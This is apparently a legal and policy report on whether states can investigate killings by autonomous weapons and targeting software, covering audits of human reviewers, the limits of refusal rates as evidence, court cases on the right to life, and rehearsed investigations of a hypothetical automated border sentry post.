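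Guards who know about this test can open every file without reading it. The auditor can make that harder by requiring a short written reason that mentions something the software's summary left out, and by searching the reasons for copied text. But even a conscientious reviewer who read the whole target file at Minab could have approved the strike, because the file repeated the outdated entry. The auditor should therefore also check whether reviewers had a source that the recommendation did not depend on, such as a recent satellite image or a list of local schools. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that look for inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed, according to the Los Angeles Times. These could help, as long as nobody takes the absence of a warning as proof that the target is sound.

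Workload limits how good the reviews can be. The auditor should count each guard's recommendations per hour, along with his other duties, and look at the busiest minutes. If eight recommendations arrive within four minutes, the guard has thirty seconds for each, even if he sees only twelve in an eight-hour shift. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that it once produced 50 targets in Gaza a year and that a machine then produced 100 in a day. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* rightly points out that these are rates of producing targets, not of attacking them. An auditor who saw such an increase would want to know how many more reviewers the army had hired. A light workload is also a risk, because a guard who sees one recommendation a month may have stopped paying attention.

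### What a refusal rate can and cannot show

The share of recommendations that reviewers refuse is the easiest test to misread. It seems the most direct because a reviewer who never refuses appears to be approving recommendations automatically.

Suppose the posts make 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. The reviewer stops 20 of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. He approves the other 980, of which 80 (8.2 per cent) are wrong. Without him, 10 per cent would have been wrong, so he makes the system slightly safer but misses four out of five errors. His refusal rate is 2 per cent, but very different reviewers could have the same rate.

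| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations among 1,000 | Wrong ones refused | Total refused | Wrong ones among the 980 approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches one error in five | 100 | 20 | 20 | 80 (8.2%) |
| Refuses at random | 100 | About 2 | 20 | About 98 (10%) |
| Catches every error | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The last reviewer does the job perfectly and refuses no more often than the other two, because the software makes fewer mistakes for him to catch. A low refusal rate may mean that the recommendations are good. A high rate could come from a poor system, a careful reviewer, or one who refuses because he has heard that auditors like refusals. To tell these cases apart, the auditor must find out which recommendations were wrong, for example by having independent experts re-examine a random sample of approvals and refusals.

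She should also check what happened after each refusal. If a guard refuses and his sergeant approves the same target two minutes later, the refusal changed nothing. A real decision requires the power to refuse, and guards lack that power if those who often refuse receive bad appraisals.

Outsiders can rarely calculate a refusal rate, because they don't know how many recommendations the software made. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that even the number of American strikes Maven's algorithms have assisted since 2017 remains classified. The US military may also have trouble auditing itself. According to Military Times, the Defense Department's inspector general found in May that the department had stopped funding a platform for managing civilian harm data, and that a senior committee on civilian harm no longer met.

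### Planting wrong recommendations

The best way to find out whether reviewers catch mistakes is to plant some in the cases they review. Airports already test their screeners this way. Their X-ray machines can insert the image of a gun or a bomb into the picture of an ordinary suitcase, and the software records whether the screener notices. At the fence, an auditor could mix recordings of people carrying branches, tools and fishing rods, all wrongly marked as armed, with recordings of real attackers.

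Unlike a false image in a suitcase, which endangers nobody, a false recommendation could lead a guard with a working gun to kill someone. The auditor would have to disconnect the guns or use a separate simulator, so the guards may realise that it is an exercise and take more care than usual. To check for this, the auditor can compare how long they take to respond in the exercise and on a normal night. If they took forty seconds in the exercise and usually take four, the result is weak evidence of how they behave on normal nights.

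As a second example, suppose she plants 50 wrong recommendations and the guards catch five. They caught 10 per cent, but 50 is a small sample, so their true detection rate could easily be higher or lower. A standard calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 22 per cent. If the true rate were 3.3 per cent, the guards would catch five or more of the 50 in only about one in forty such exercises. Catching five or fewer would be about as rare if the true rate were 22 per cent.

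The reviewer in the first illustration caught 20 per cent of errors, so he could have produced this result by chance. The auditor therefore can't say exactly how poor the guards are, but she can say that they almost certainly miss more than three-quarters of errors like these. That should be enough to stop anyone relying on their approval. To get a more precise figure, she could plant 500 errors. If the guards caught 50 of them, the interval for their catch rate would narrow to about 7.5 to 13 per cent.

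The same figures help to interpret real refusals. Suppose the guards refused 20 recommendations last year that later proved to be wrong. If they catch 10 per cent of errors, the posts probably made about 200 wrong recommendations. The ends of the interval give a range of about 90 to 600. Even at 90, the guards would have approved about 70 wrong recommendations.

These calculations assume that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones and that each is a separate test. If the planted errors are too obvious, the results will overstate how well guards catch real errors, and if they are impossible to spot, the results will understate it. If ten guards took part and one of them caught all five errors, the average would not describe any of them, so the auditor should also report each guard's results. She must also count how often guards refuse correct recommendations, because a guard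 who refused everything would catch every planted error but be useless in an attack.

The proportion of errors in the exercise also affects the result. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. If half the recommendations in an exercise are wrong, the guards will probably catch a much larger share of the errors than they would on nights when nearly all the recommendations are right. The auditor should plant errors at close to the real rate and run the exercise for longer so that it includes enough of them.

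A poor result in the exercise is evidence of how the guards generally work, but it cannot prove what one guard did at ten past two, because even in a unit that catches 10 per cent of errors, some guards sometimes look carefully. Investigators of the death also need the log of that decision and an interview with the guard who made it. The result is better evidence against the state. If officials had known for a year that their guards missed nine in ten planted errors, and had kept the posts switched on with four screens to a guard, investigators would have good reason to treat the officials as responsible for the shot, as well as the guard who pressed the button.

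## Whether the duty to investigate can support a ban

Suppose campaigners ask a court to order the state to switch off the posts at the fence for good. They argue that nobody can properly investigate a killing that no person decided on, so the posts must be unlawful. The state offers to install better recorders and send more detectives next time. Whether that offer is enough depends on which of these conclusions the duty to investigate supports:

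- All autonomous weapons are unlawful, however good their records are.
- An autonomous weapon is unlawful if nobody can properly investigate its killings.
- A state may use the weapon, but it must make up for any evidence that the weapon fails to leave.

A total ban would remove every post from the fence, including one whose records met the full specification. A ban on weapons whose killings nobody can investigate would remove a post that overwrites its memory every hour, and perhaps one whose software nobody can explain. A duty to make up for missing evidence would leave both of these posts in place and require investigators to look for other cameras, footprints and people who knew the dead man.

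### The case for outlawing the weapons

In his 2013 report, Heyns wrote that if it proved inappropriate or impractical to hold anyone responsible for what a weapon did, from the programmers to the political leaders, every use of it would go unpunished. He argued that a weapon whose nature makes responsibility impossible should count as "unethical and unlawful as an abhorrent weapon".

This claim helps the campaigners because it places the fault in the weapon. The state could not fix such a fault by improving its investigations, and a court could object before anyone had died. But the claim is conditional, and Heyns went on to suggest ways to avoid the problem. States could assign responsibility in advance, split it among several people, amend the rules on command responsibility, or put more emphasis on the responsibility of the state itself. If any of these measures worked, the weapon's nature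 would not make responsibility impossible. Responsibility is also broader than investigation, since an investigation can succeed and still find that nobody committed a crime.

Heyns called on each state to declare a moratorium on at least testing, producing, assembling, transferring, acquiring, deploying and using these weapons until states had agreed on an international framework for them. He also proposed a panel of experts that would report within a year. He worried that people may know little about a technology's risks before anyone develops it, and that once armies have it, vested interests may prevent effective control.

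That is a reason to wait even if some of the weapons turn out to be lawful, as Heyns thought they might. A weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law of war. But a weapon might not comply if it had to tell a fighter in plain clothes from a civilian holding a large piece of metal, a case that looks much like that of the man with the branch.

The most categorical claim that autonomous weapons cannot meet a state's duties is in the abstract of *Positive Human Rights Obligation of States* (Akkuş, 2022). It states that, under existing case law, autonomous weapons cannot comply with positive obligations, which are duties to act to protect a right and include the duty to investigate. But the article concludes that nothing in the case law suggests the weapons will be unable to comply. Its discussion of investigations supports that conclusion, so the abstract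 is poor authority for a ban.

That discussion closely follows the wording of Mauri (2019), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights Law*, so the two should not count as independent opinions. Mauri thinks the duty to investigate may not require a person at the moment of firing, provided that people can afterwards trace how and why the weapon acted as it did, and assign responsibility if the force was unlawful. If the operators could not find out why the weapon acted, he writes, that would "impinge on the procedural obligation", meaning the duty to investigate. Mauri therefore offers the clearest support for a ban on weapons that nobody can investigate, though he does not think the duty requires a total ban.

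Mauri calls a weapon that people can understand in this way "legible", a term he borrows from data protection law. Some scholars in that field combine the right to know the reasons behind an automated decision with the right not to be subject to a decision made wholly by software. These rights give campaigners limited help, because the European Union's data protection regulation does not cover police work against crime, and the man at the fence is dead and cannot ask for an explanation. Akkuş adds that the right to avoid automated decisions has exceptions, for instance when a law authorises the decision and includes appropriate safeguards.

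A more ambitious argument for a total ban relies on the rule against arbitrary killing. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that a decision to kill is inherently arbitrary if no human makes it. If he is right, every death caused by an autonomous weapon violates the right to life, however well it is investigated.

Mauri tests Asaro's claim against the history of the word "arbitrary". When states drafted the Covenant, some delegates took it to mean "unlawful", and others took it to mean "unjust" even where domestic law allowed the killing. Later practice extended it to killings that are unpredictable, unreasonable, unnecessary or disproportionate, or that lack due process. None of these meanings depends on who or what decides to kill, so Mauri regards the claim as at most a proposal for future law.

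But he sees a narrower problem, which is that people may be unable to judge whether a killing was reasonable if they cannot explain it. Because an unreasonable killing is arbitrary, he suggests reading the rule against arbitrary killing as a requirement that every automated decision to use lethal force be explainable. If a court accepted this, the state could no longer defend itself by saying that its investigators had done their best, because the breach would lie in the killing itself. The weakness of this reading is that a shot can be justified even if no one can explain it.

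### A duty of means

A state could first argue that the duty to investigate is only an obligation of means. Akkuş quotes the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Pueblo Bello Massacre v. Colombia* (2006) to the same effect. From that case law, this report constructs the objection to a ban that a state may use a weapon that makes an investigation likely to fail, as long as its investigators work hard.

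The campaigners can reply, as supporters of a design duty do, that the state cannot plead a shortage of evidence that it created itself. The state is unlucky if lightning destroys a post's memory, but it could have foreseen and prevented the missing record if an official bought a post with no lasting memory because it cost less. The rule on identifying numbers for masked police suggests that reasonable steps can include those taken before a death.

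This reply works well in the case of the post that overwrites its memory, because the state could reasonably have bought a better drive at little cost. It is harder to apply to software that nobody can explain, however much the state spends. The state foresaw that problem too, but could have avoided it only by using different software or a guard. A court would then have to decide whether it was reasonable to expect the state to pay for guards. The court seems likely to say yes for a quiet border, and much less likely to for one under missile attack.

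The reply also gives a court no way to decide how much failure is too much. If investigators can explain nine in ten of a post's test shots, an obligation of means presumably tolerates the tenth, since investigations of police shootings sometimes fail as well. If they can explain only one in ten, it is absurd to call the other nine bad luck. No judgment discussed here sets a threshold between these cases. The reply cannot support a total ban either, because it depends on evidence being missing, and it therefore does not apply to a post with complete and readable records.

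### Finding a violation does not outlaw a weapon

Another objection, also constructed from the case law, is that courts can condemn a failed investigation without banning the weapon. In the cases about Pearse Jordan and Tarık Ataykaya, the European Court of Human Rights found that the state had violated the right to life, but it did not tell the police to give up pistols or tear-gas launchers. A court that followed this pattern would condemn the investigation into the death at the fence and leave the posts running.

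The reply appeals to the state's general duty to regulate force before anyone uses it. Akkuş quotes *Giuliani and Gaggio*, in which the Court required "an appropriate legal and administrative framework" limiting when officers may use firearms. The Court has also found violations because of a state's choice of weapons. In *Isayeva v. Russia*, it held that Russia had not taken the necessary care for civilian lives when its aircraft dropped large explosive bombs on the Chechen village of Katyr-Yurt.

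In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), the Court objected to the flame-throwers, grenade launchers and tank cannon that Russian forces had used at a school where terrorists were holding hundreds of hostages. In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia*, however, the Court accepted the gas that Russia used to end a siege in a Moscow theatre as proportionate, because it was dangerous but not meant to kill, and left the hostages a high chance of survival.

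The Court can therefore examine a state's choice of weapon and find that the choice violated the right to life. But in these cases it examined how a weapon endangered people in a particular place. It did not consider what evidence the weapon would leave, and it did not declare flame-throwers unlawful everywhere.

*Tagayeva* is more useful to the campaigners. In that case the Court referred to a "clear distribution of lines of responsibilities", and Mauri argues that a state which fails to provide this for autonomous weapons may thereby violate the duty to investigate. A court could therefore condemn how a state had set up its posts, as well as how it investigated killings afterwards. That judgment would apply to all forty posts if they were set up the same way, and the state would have to comply with it. In practice this would be close to a ban on those posts, but the state could end it by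 replacing the drives and naming the people in charge.

### Artillery, mines and shootings without witnesses

Another objection to a ban is that the same argument may make many ordinary weapons unlawful, because they too can leave investigators with little evidence. An artillery shell can destroy the people it hits and everything near them. A mine may kill someone years after the soldier who laid it has gone home, and a police officer who shoots a man in an empty alley can lie about it. This objection is again inferred from the cases, in which investigators struggled to explain deaths from rifles, pistols and a tear-gas grenade. The judges demanded better investigations and did not suggest that the weapons were unlawful.

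The campaigners can answer part of this. Someone gives a gun crew its target, usually with coordinates and a time, so investigators have people to question and probably a log to read. They can also question the officer in the alley, and a camera would make it harder for him to lie. In both cases a person knew something about that particular use of force, even if little evidence remained where the victim died.

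Anti-personnel mines are a harder case, because they kill without anyone deciding on the victim and keep no record. Supporters of a ban point out that many states banned these mines in a 1997 treaty. Heyns's *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, published four years after his UN report, used them to answer the claim that a weapon with some lawful uses should stay legal. An army could conceivably use an anti-personnel mine lawfully, he argued, but the risk of abuse is high enough to justify a ban. The same could be true of autonomous weapons.

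That is a good reason for states to negotiate a ban, but it is evidence against the duty to investigate already containing one. If the duty could outlaw a weapon by itself, states would not have needed a treaty against mines. The treaty binds only the states that joined it. Its rationale was the harm that such weapons do to civilians, as Heyns described it in 2013, and not missing evidence.

A ban limited to weapons that nobody can investigate survives this objection, but its supporters must apply it consistently, not only to software. If a state knowingly issues its police with launchers and cartridges that nobody can trace, and keeps no list of who carried them, the rule should prohibit that too. Governments may not welcome such a rule, but it would at least have helped Tarık Ataykaya's family.

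### What happens when the technology improves

Heyns himself described as "pragmatic" the objections that autonomous weapons select the wrong targets or leave nobody accountable, and noted that these objections depend on the state of the technology and the law. An objection based on missing evidence also has this weakness. Mauri cites a 2016 study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, for the idea that a weapon could carry a black box that helps people understand why it acted. If such a black box worked reliably, the objection would not apply to weapons that carried one.

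The campaigners might reply that many legal rules depend on facts that can change. An inspector may close an unsafe bridge even if engineers will probably repair it, and reopening the bridge doesn't mean the closure was a mistake. The duty to investigate could likewise keep a weapon out of use for as long as investigators cannot understand its killings. Heyns's proposed moratorium was also temporary, although it would have ended when states reached an agreement rather than when a weapon passed a test.

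The reply is sound, but it cannot justify a permanent ban. That would require an objection that still applies to an autonomous weapon with a perfect recorder and software a judge could understand.

### When humanitarian law governs the killing

In wartime, a government would argue that the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, decides which weapons its army may use. This makes a ban difficult to support, as Shany and Shereshevsky explain. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found no rule that makes a weapon's lawfulness depend on specific authorisation, so a weapon is lawful unless a rule prohibits it. The law of war prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, but has no comparable rule about weapons that leave too little evidence.

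Shany and Shereshevsky conclude that, without a specific agreement, it is difficult to say that existing law prohibits autonomous weapons. They cite scholars who think the law of war might sometimes require such weapons, if they would reduce suffering and somebody remained accountable. The International Committee of the Red Cross has asked states to agree to ban some uses of autonomous weapons, which suggests it does not think the law already prohibits all of them.

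Heyns accepted that humanitarian law determines whether a killing in combat is arbitrary. But he argued that the right to life has a second component, accountability, and that a lack of proper accountability violates the right even if the weapon rarely makes mistakes. He wrote that although accountability often fails in practice, it is important that it be possible in principle. This is probably the best available test for a ban on weapons whose killings nobody can investigate. An army would still pass if it lost evidence in the chaos of a battle, but not if it chose a weapon that made investigation impossible even in calm conditions.

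Shany and Shereshevsky offer another possible reply. Lawyers usually give the law of war priority on the battlefield because states wrote it to govern war. But human rights law might take priority on humanitarian concerns that nobody anticipated when states codified the law of war. Shany and Shereshevsky make this argument about human control, and a lawyer could try to extend it to evidence.

States may reject new duties derived from general principles. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross published guidance arguing from the principles of humanity and military necessity that soldiers must use the least harmful means available, even against lawful targets. Key states and commentators largely rejected it. A court that derived a wartime weapons ban from the duty to investigate would probably meet at least as much resistance. A ruling that required the army to keep records would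 be easier to defend.

### Comparing machines with real soldiers

Some scholars object that critics judge machines too harshly and soldiers too leniently. According to Shany and Shereshevsky, Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller think the debate tends to downplay human limitations. In a 2013 article, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher proposed that some autonomous weapons, if properly developed and regulated, could put civilians at less risk than other weapons do. These points are about how soldiers and machines treat civilians, but they also create a problem for any ban based on the duty to investigate.

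Suppose guards at the fence kill ten unarmed people by mistake each year, and investigators can explain eight of the deaths. Posts with opaque software would kill two people by mistake, and investigators could explain neither death. If the state had to go back to using guards, investigators could explain eight deaths a year, but eight more people would die, and few of the families would think that worthwhile.

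The comparison is a weaker objection to the duty to investigate than it seems, partly because the state usually doesn't have to choose. A recorder does not make a post shoot more people, so the state can save the eight lives and still keep records. It has to choose only if the posts make fewer mistakes than any alternative and nobody can explain the mistakes they do make.

The figures also depend on investigations. Somebody has to find out which of the dead were unarmed before anyone can claim that the posts killed only two people by mistake. At the fence, a branch beside a body might be enough to show that the person was unarmed. But when drones destroy cars and everyone in them, an army that does not investigate cannot know how many of the strikes were mistakes, so its claim that drones are more accurate than pilots deserves little trust.

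Heyns agreed that the fair comparison is with human beings in the same situation, because soldiers often break the law too. He imagined experts trying to tell from the results of attacks which ones a machine had carried out. But he thought autonomous weapons should face closer scrutiny than the average soldier. Societies hold airlines to stricter safety standards than drivers, and courts often forgive soldiers partly because their peers judge them. A state that replaces its guards with automated sentry posts should therefore expect investigators to ask for more than they could get from a guard.

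### The freedom not to kill

Shany and Shereshevsky avoid most of these objections by leaving responsibility out of their argument. They also assume that autonomous weapons can follow the law of war at least as well as soldiers can. Good records and accurate targeting therefore would not answer their argument. They start from the premise, which they regard as uncontested, that the law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to.

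Their main example, taken from the philosopher Michael Walzer, is a story in George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but he did not fire, partly because a man holding up his trousers seemed too much like himself. The law allowed the shot, and a machine programmed to attack enemy soldiers would presumably have taken it.

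For Shany and Shereshevsky, compassion is only one reason this freedom matters. A soldier might hold his fire on a whim, and the man in his sights can hope for that. Once someone sends out an autonomous weapon, they argue, the outcome is fixed and neither side can expect anything else, which they think damages human dignity. They also fear that armies would end up using all the force the law permits against every lawful target.

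No investigation could protect this freedom. If a machine had shot the man with the trousers, investigators with a perfect log would have found a lawful attack on an enemy soldier and closed the case. The argument therefore applies to autonomous weapons that keep perfect logs, which the duty to investigate cannot rule out.

Heller argues against relying on compassion, insisting that anyone who counts the civilians a compassionate soldier might spare must also count those whom soldiers kill on purpose. Shany and Shereshevsky quote this passage and reply that they are defending choice, not any particular emotion. Their reply seems to answer him only partly, because a soldier who is free to spare a man is also able to murder one. They do allow for this by conceding that if autonomous weapons dramatically outperformed people and greatly reduced suffering, those gains could outweigh the value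 of choice.

Shany and Shereshevsky also concede that an engineer could program a weapon to hold its fire when a soldier typically would, which would weaken their argument. They see few signs that states plan to build one. A critic could add that the officer who deploys the weapon also has a choice, since she can decide not to use it. But Shany and Shereshevsky are concerned with control during the attack itself, when someone can still see the target.

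Their argument applies much better to war than to the fence. In peacetime, a guard who may lawfully shoot is usually trying to save someone, and that person may die if the guard holds his fire on a whim. The man with the branch needed someone to recognise that he was harmless, not to show him mercy. The argument from the duty to investigate, by contrast, is strongest at a peacetime border, where the state has few excuses for missing evidence, and weakest on a battlefield.

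### Killing in the abstract

In 2017, Heyns based his own argument on dignity. He argued that the right to life protects a dignified life and not just biological survival, and that dignity means treating each person as a separate and irreplaceable individual. Somebody must therefore consider, as far as possible, whether force is necessary in each case. The person who programs or activates a fully autonomous weapon cannot do this, because he decides in advance about hypothetical people. In Heyns's view, the weapon reduces its target to an object for destruction, even if the target is an enemy fighter whom a soldier could lawfully kill.

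He compared this with the mandatory death penalty. A legislature that imposes death on everyone who commits a certain crime prevents the judge from considering whether a particular defendant should die, and many lawyers regard that as a violation of the right to life. The comparison is a good one because a target profile also marks a category of people for death, and the software cannot make an exception for a reason that nobody thought of.

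Heyns's other legal example is less helpful. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister authorise shooting down a civilian aircraft in an attack like those of 11 September 2001. The court relied partly on the dignity of the people on board. Heyns thought the law was wrong partly because it meant deciding about a hypothetical case in advance. But the minister would have decided about a particular aircraft on the day, using the information he had, and the court still struck the law down. The case is therefore weak evidence that dignity always requires a human decision, though it does show that a human decision may not be enough to protect dignity.

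Heyns accepted that more people might die under a ban. He argued that human rights law forbids torture even when it might save people, and limits mass surveillance even when it might expose a terrorist plot. Someone who thinks the dignity of an enemy fighter matters less than the lives of civilians will not find this persuasive. Heyns replied that fully autonomous weapons also threaten civilians, through mistakes for which nobody may be accountable, and that they threaten the dignity of the people in whose name an army uses them.

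Even this argument does not extend to a total ban. Heyns wanted to prohibit weapons that lack meaningful human control, but he understood such control fairly broadly. He thought it might exist if a weapon entered a building to attack one commander whom a person had identified, and struck soon after its release. He could even imagine that the original programming would be enough if people had a real opportunity to override the machine. In either case, the weapon could still make its final attack without further human action.

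The treaties also differ in how they protect dignity. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights expressly protects it, but Heyns noted that the Covenant mentions it only in passing and that the European Convention does not list it as a right. He concluded that only a new legal norm could keep the long-term use of autonomous weapons under human control. Shany and Shereshevsky find more support for human control in human rights law than in the law of war, but they don't claim that either expressly requires it. Both arguments can therefore justify a much wider ban than the duty to investigate can, but mainly as reasons for states to adopt one, whereas the duty is already law.

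### How far each conclusion holds

The duty to investigate does not support a total ban. Every reply that helps the campaigners depends on the evidence being missing or impossible to understand, and some autonomous weapons may have neither problem. To remove all such weapons, the campaigners will need a treaty, and they should argue for it on grounds such as dignity or the freedom not to kill. In 2025 Shany and Shereshevsky thought it unlikely that the UN group of government experts discussing these weapons would agree on a treaty.

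A narrower prohibition is defensible in peacetime. A state should not let a weapon kill people if the state knows, or ought to know, that investigators could not establish whether the killings were justified, and if it has a reasonable alternative. No court discussed here has said this, but it follows if the duty to investigate requires reasonable steps that begin before a death. This prohibition would rule out the post that overwrites its memory every hour. In war, the same reasoning strongly supports keeping records but gives much weaker support for prohibiting a weapon.

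Opaque software is the hardest case. Even if nobody can explain why the software classified the branch as a rifle, investigators could decide from the video and the settings log that the shot was unjustified, and find people to question about it. A court might accept that as an effective investigation. Or it might require the reasons for targeting this particular man, as the UN Human Rights Committee does, and find that a score of 0.71 is not a reason. Opacity alone probably does not make a weapon unlawful, but a state that chooses opaque software needs unusually good evidence of everything else.

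The duty to make up for missing evidence has the firmest support, because the European Court of Human Rights required particular efforts of this kind after the police violence alleged in Munich. It is also the easiest duty for a state to accept, since the state can keep its posts running. But if investigators search for another camera, a witness or a footprint after the first death and find nothing, the state then knows that its posts can kill people in ways its investigators cannot explain. If it leaves the other thirty-nine running with the same memory and one kills somebody the following winter, it can no longer claim that it did everything it reasonably could.

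## Deciding before deployment whether a system can be investigated

Before switching on the first post, the state could have learned that its investigators would be unable to explain a death. It could have staged a shooting at the fence, with a dummy in place of the man, and asked outsiders to find out why the gun had fired. If they had failed, officials could have changed or rejected the posts before anyone was killed.

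Demanding such a test costs least before the purchase, when the ministry can make payment depend on the result. Once it owns forty posts, it has to pay the manufacturer to alter each of them, and the officials who chose them have a motive not to look for faults. The test can also be demanded later, when lawyers review a new weapon, when the law authorises the police to use it, and when an officer approves a particular operation.

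### What a weapons review covers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires a state to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, so a reviewer can object while engineers can still change the design.

The reviewer must consider the Protocol and "any other rule of international law applicable" to the state. For a state that has joined the Covenant or the European Convention, those words naturally include the right to life, and with it the duty to investigate. A defence ministry could reply that the article concerns warfare, where the law of war decides which weapons are lawful. *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (Cottier, 2023), a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, also describes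 the article as a duty to make new weapons comply with the law of war, which is narrower than the treaty's wording. Even if the article does cover the right to life, no rule expressly prohibits a weapon that leaves no evidence, so the reviewer would still need the argument for a design duty.

Some systems may never undergo an Article 36 review. A border police force that buys sentry posts in peacetime can argue it is not acquiring a means of warfare. An army can argue that software which only recommends targets is not a weapon. But Article 36 also covers new "methods" of warfare, and using a machine that produces hundreds of targets a day looks very much like one.

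The Protocol prescribes no procedure for reviews, so states can organise them differently. It also does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders can rarely check the results. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews new weapons under its own rules.

The Pentagon has a separate policy for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires senior officials to approve many such weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The weapons' design must leave the people who command and operate them an "appropriate" degree of judgement about using force. The directive also applies the department's ethical principles for AI, including traceability, which calls for auditable methods, data sources and design documents.

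That principle would help an investigator learn how engineers built and trained a classifier, but it does not plainly require a weapon to store what it detected before a particular shot. It is also meant to help the department's own staff understand the technology, not to give an outside prosecutor access. Senator Schiff's bill would add the missing records but would not give outsiders access to them.

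### Borders, police and single operations

Cottier left police use of autonomous weapons for a separate report, because it did not seem to arise in the Council of Europe's member states at the time. But he does discuss a border case, *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), in which three former East German leaders challenged their convictions over the deaths of people who had tried to flee to the West. East Germany had used anti-personnel mines and guns that fired automatically, and had ordered its guards to "annihilate" border violators and protect the border at all costs. The European Court of Human Rights considered that these practices flagrantly violated the right to life.

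Cottier concludes that somebody must control each use of an automated weapon and assess whether the force is necessary. Otherwise, he expects a court to treat the killing as automated and indiscriminate. A government could distinguish the East German case, since those guns fired at anyone and the posts at the fence at least try to pick out attackers. The orders to the guards also made the East German system much worse. But at both borders a gun could kill someone without anybody asking whether that person had to die. An official who authorises the posts for police use should have to explain why the difference in the software is enough.

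When an officer approves a particular operation, the question covers only one place and one period. Cottier thinks the planning rules from *McCann* would probably be stricter for an autonomous weapon than for soldiers, because the weapon may start using force by itself. He also doubts that a state could excuse a mistaken killing by citing the honest belief of the person who launched the weapon, since that belief may be out of date when the weapon fires. The approving officer should therefore record what she knows about the area and how long she expects it to remain true. For example, if she expects shepherds to arrive at six, the automatic mode should end before then.

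### The Parliamentary Assembly's position

According to Cottier, who was responsible for the report, the Assembly's legal affairs committee unanimously adopted a draft resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2022. Under the draft, the Assembly would support a two-tier approach proposed by several European states. States would recognise that weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command are already unlawful, and agree on rules for other weapons with some autonomy. The long-term goal is a binding treaty, with a voluntary code of conduct in the meantime. If the UN talks had no prospect of success, member states could consider starting work at the Council of Europe.

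The committee's passage on malfunctions is the most useful one for an investigator. The committee wanted states to test a weapon before using it and verify that it is predictable, reliable and unlikely to break the law through error or poor design. After a malfunction, investigators must be able to establish legal responsibility by examining whether people had adequate control. They should also be able to trace an unlawful act to those who designed, manufactured, programmed or deployed the weapon, and ultimately to the state.

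The committee did not specify any records, but nobody could examine human control without records. A ministry that accepted the committee's demand would therefore have to ask before deployment how anyone could meet it.

### How to rehearse an investigation

No judgment discussed here requires a state to rehearse an investigation. Suppose the ministry voluntarily rehearses one and appoints a review board that can reject the posts.

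The board begins by listing the deaths the system could cause. At the fence, the software might classify an unarmed man or one of the state's own patrols as an attacker, or fire at an attacker who has already surrendered. A stray round might hit a child behind the target, and a short circuit might fire the gun without a command from the software. The manufacturer's engineers should not write this list alone, because they are likely to think of the failures they have already prevented.

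A test team then stages one of these deaths on a firing range, using a dummy. It secretly introduces a fault, writes down what happened and seals the account. The investigators should come from outside the ministry, the border guard and the manufacturer. A detective, a prosecutor and an independent software engineer would be a reasonable choice. Somebody should also play the sister, because relatives ask questions that professionals overlook.

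The investigators receive only what they would have after a real death. If a patrol would find the body four hours after the shot, they start with the data that would remain by then. If the manufacturer would take three months to answer a request, its engineer must not give them the answer informally.

The investigators answer the four questions in writing, citing their evidence, and the test team then opens the sealed account. The board lists every question the investigators could not answer and the evidence they lacked, along with any answers that were wrong or depended on the manufacturer's help. Wrong answers are more dangerous than missing ones because, after a real death, a confident mistake could convict an innocent engineer or clear a guilty one.

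One successful rehearsal is weak evidence that investigators can reliably explain deaths. Investigators who would fail to explain one death in ten still have about a 35 per cent chance of succeeding in all of ten rehearsals (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). It takes 29 successes in a row to bring that chance below 5 per cent, and the result applies to real deaths only if the staged ones resemble them. A ministry that chooses which deaths to stage can pass by choosing easy ones, so an outside body should choose them.

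The board then has to decide what to do about the list.

| Decision | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign the system | It had the missing information but did not keep it | Redesign costs time and money, and the new version needs its own rehearsal |
| Restrict its use | The evidence cannot survive, but a narrower use leaves less to explain | Commanders may widen the limits later |
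| Require a human decision | Investigators need a reason for killing this person that the software cannot give | Decisions take longer, guards need wages, and approval may become nominal |
| Refuse deployment | No affordable change would let investigators judge whether a killing was justified | The state loses whatever protection the system offered |

### The border sentry

In the rehearsal at the fence, the test team lowers the firing threshold from 0.90 to 0.70, and at ten past two the post shoots a dummy holding a branch. When the investigators arrive at six, the post has already erased the data from the shooting, because it overwrites its memory every hour. The investigators find three cartridge cases and three holes in the dummy. They cannot tell whether the loudspeaker gave a warning, and they wrongly blame the shooting on a short circuit.

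The board orders a redesign, and the manufacturer fits a recorder that meets the full specification. In the second rehearsal, the investigators find the score of 0.71, the lowered threshold and the name of the person who lowered it. They still cannot explain why the classifier mistook the branch for a rifle, but they can show that the shot was unjustified and they know whom to question, which is probably enough for an effective investigation.

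It would be a mistake to approve the post on that basis. The rehearsal produced strong evidence that the post shoots people carrying branches, and a board whose form covers only records could overlook this. Restoring the threshold to 0.90 would prevent the mistake staged in the rehearsal, but the post would still kill without anyone having judged whether a particular person threatened a life.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that states developing autonomous weapons for use against people may also use them outside war, in law enforcement. The ICRC thinks this would likely be incompatible with the human rights rules on absolute necessity, last resort, precaution and accountability.

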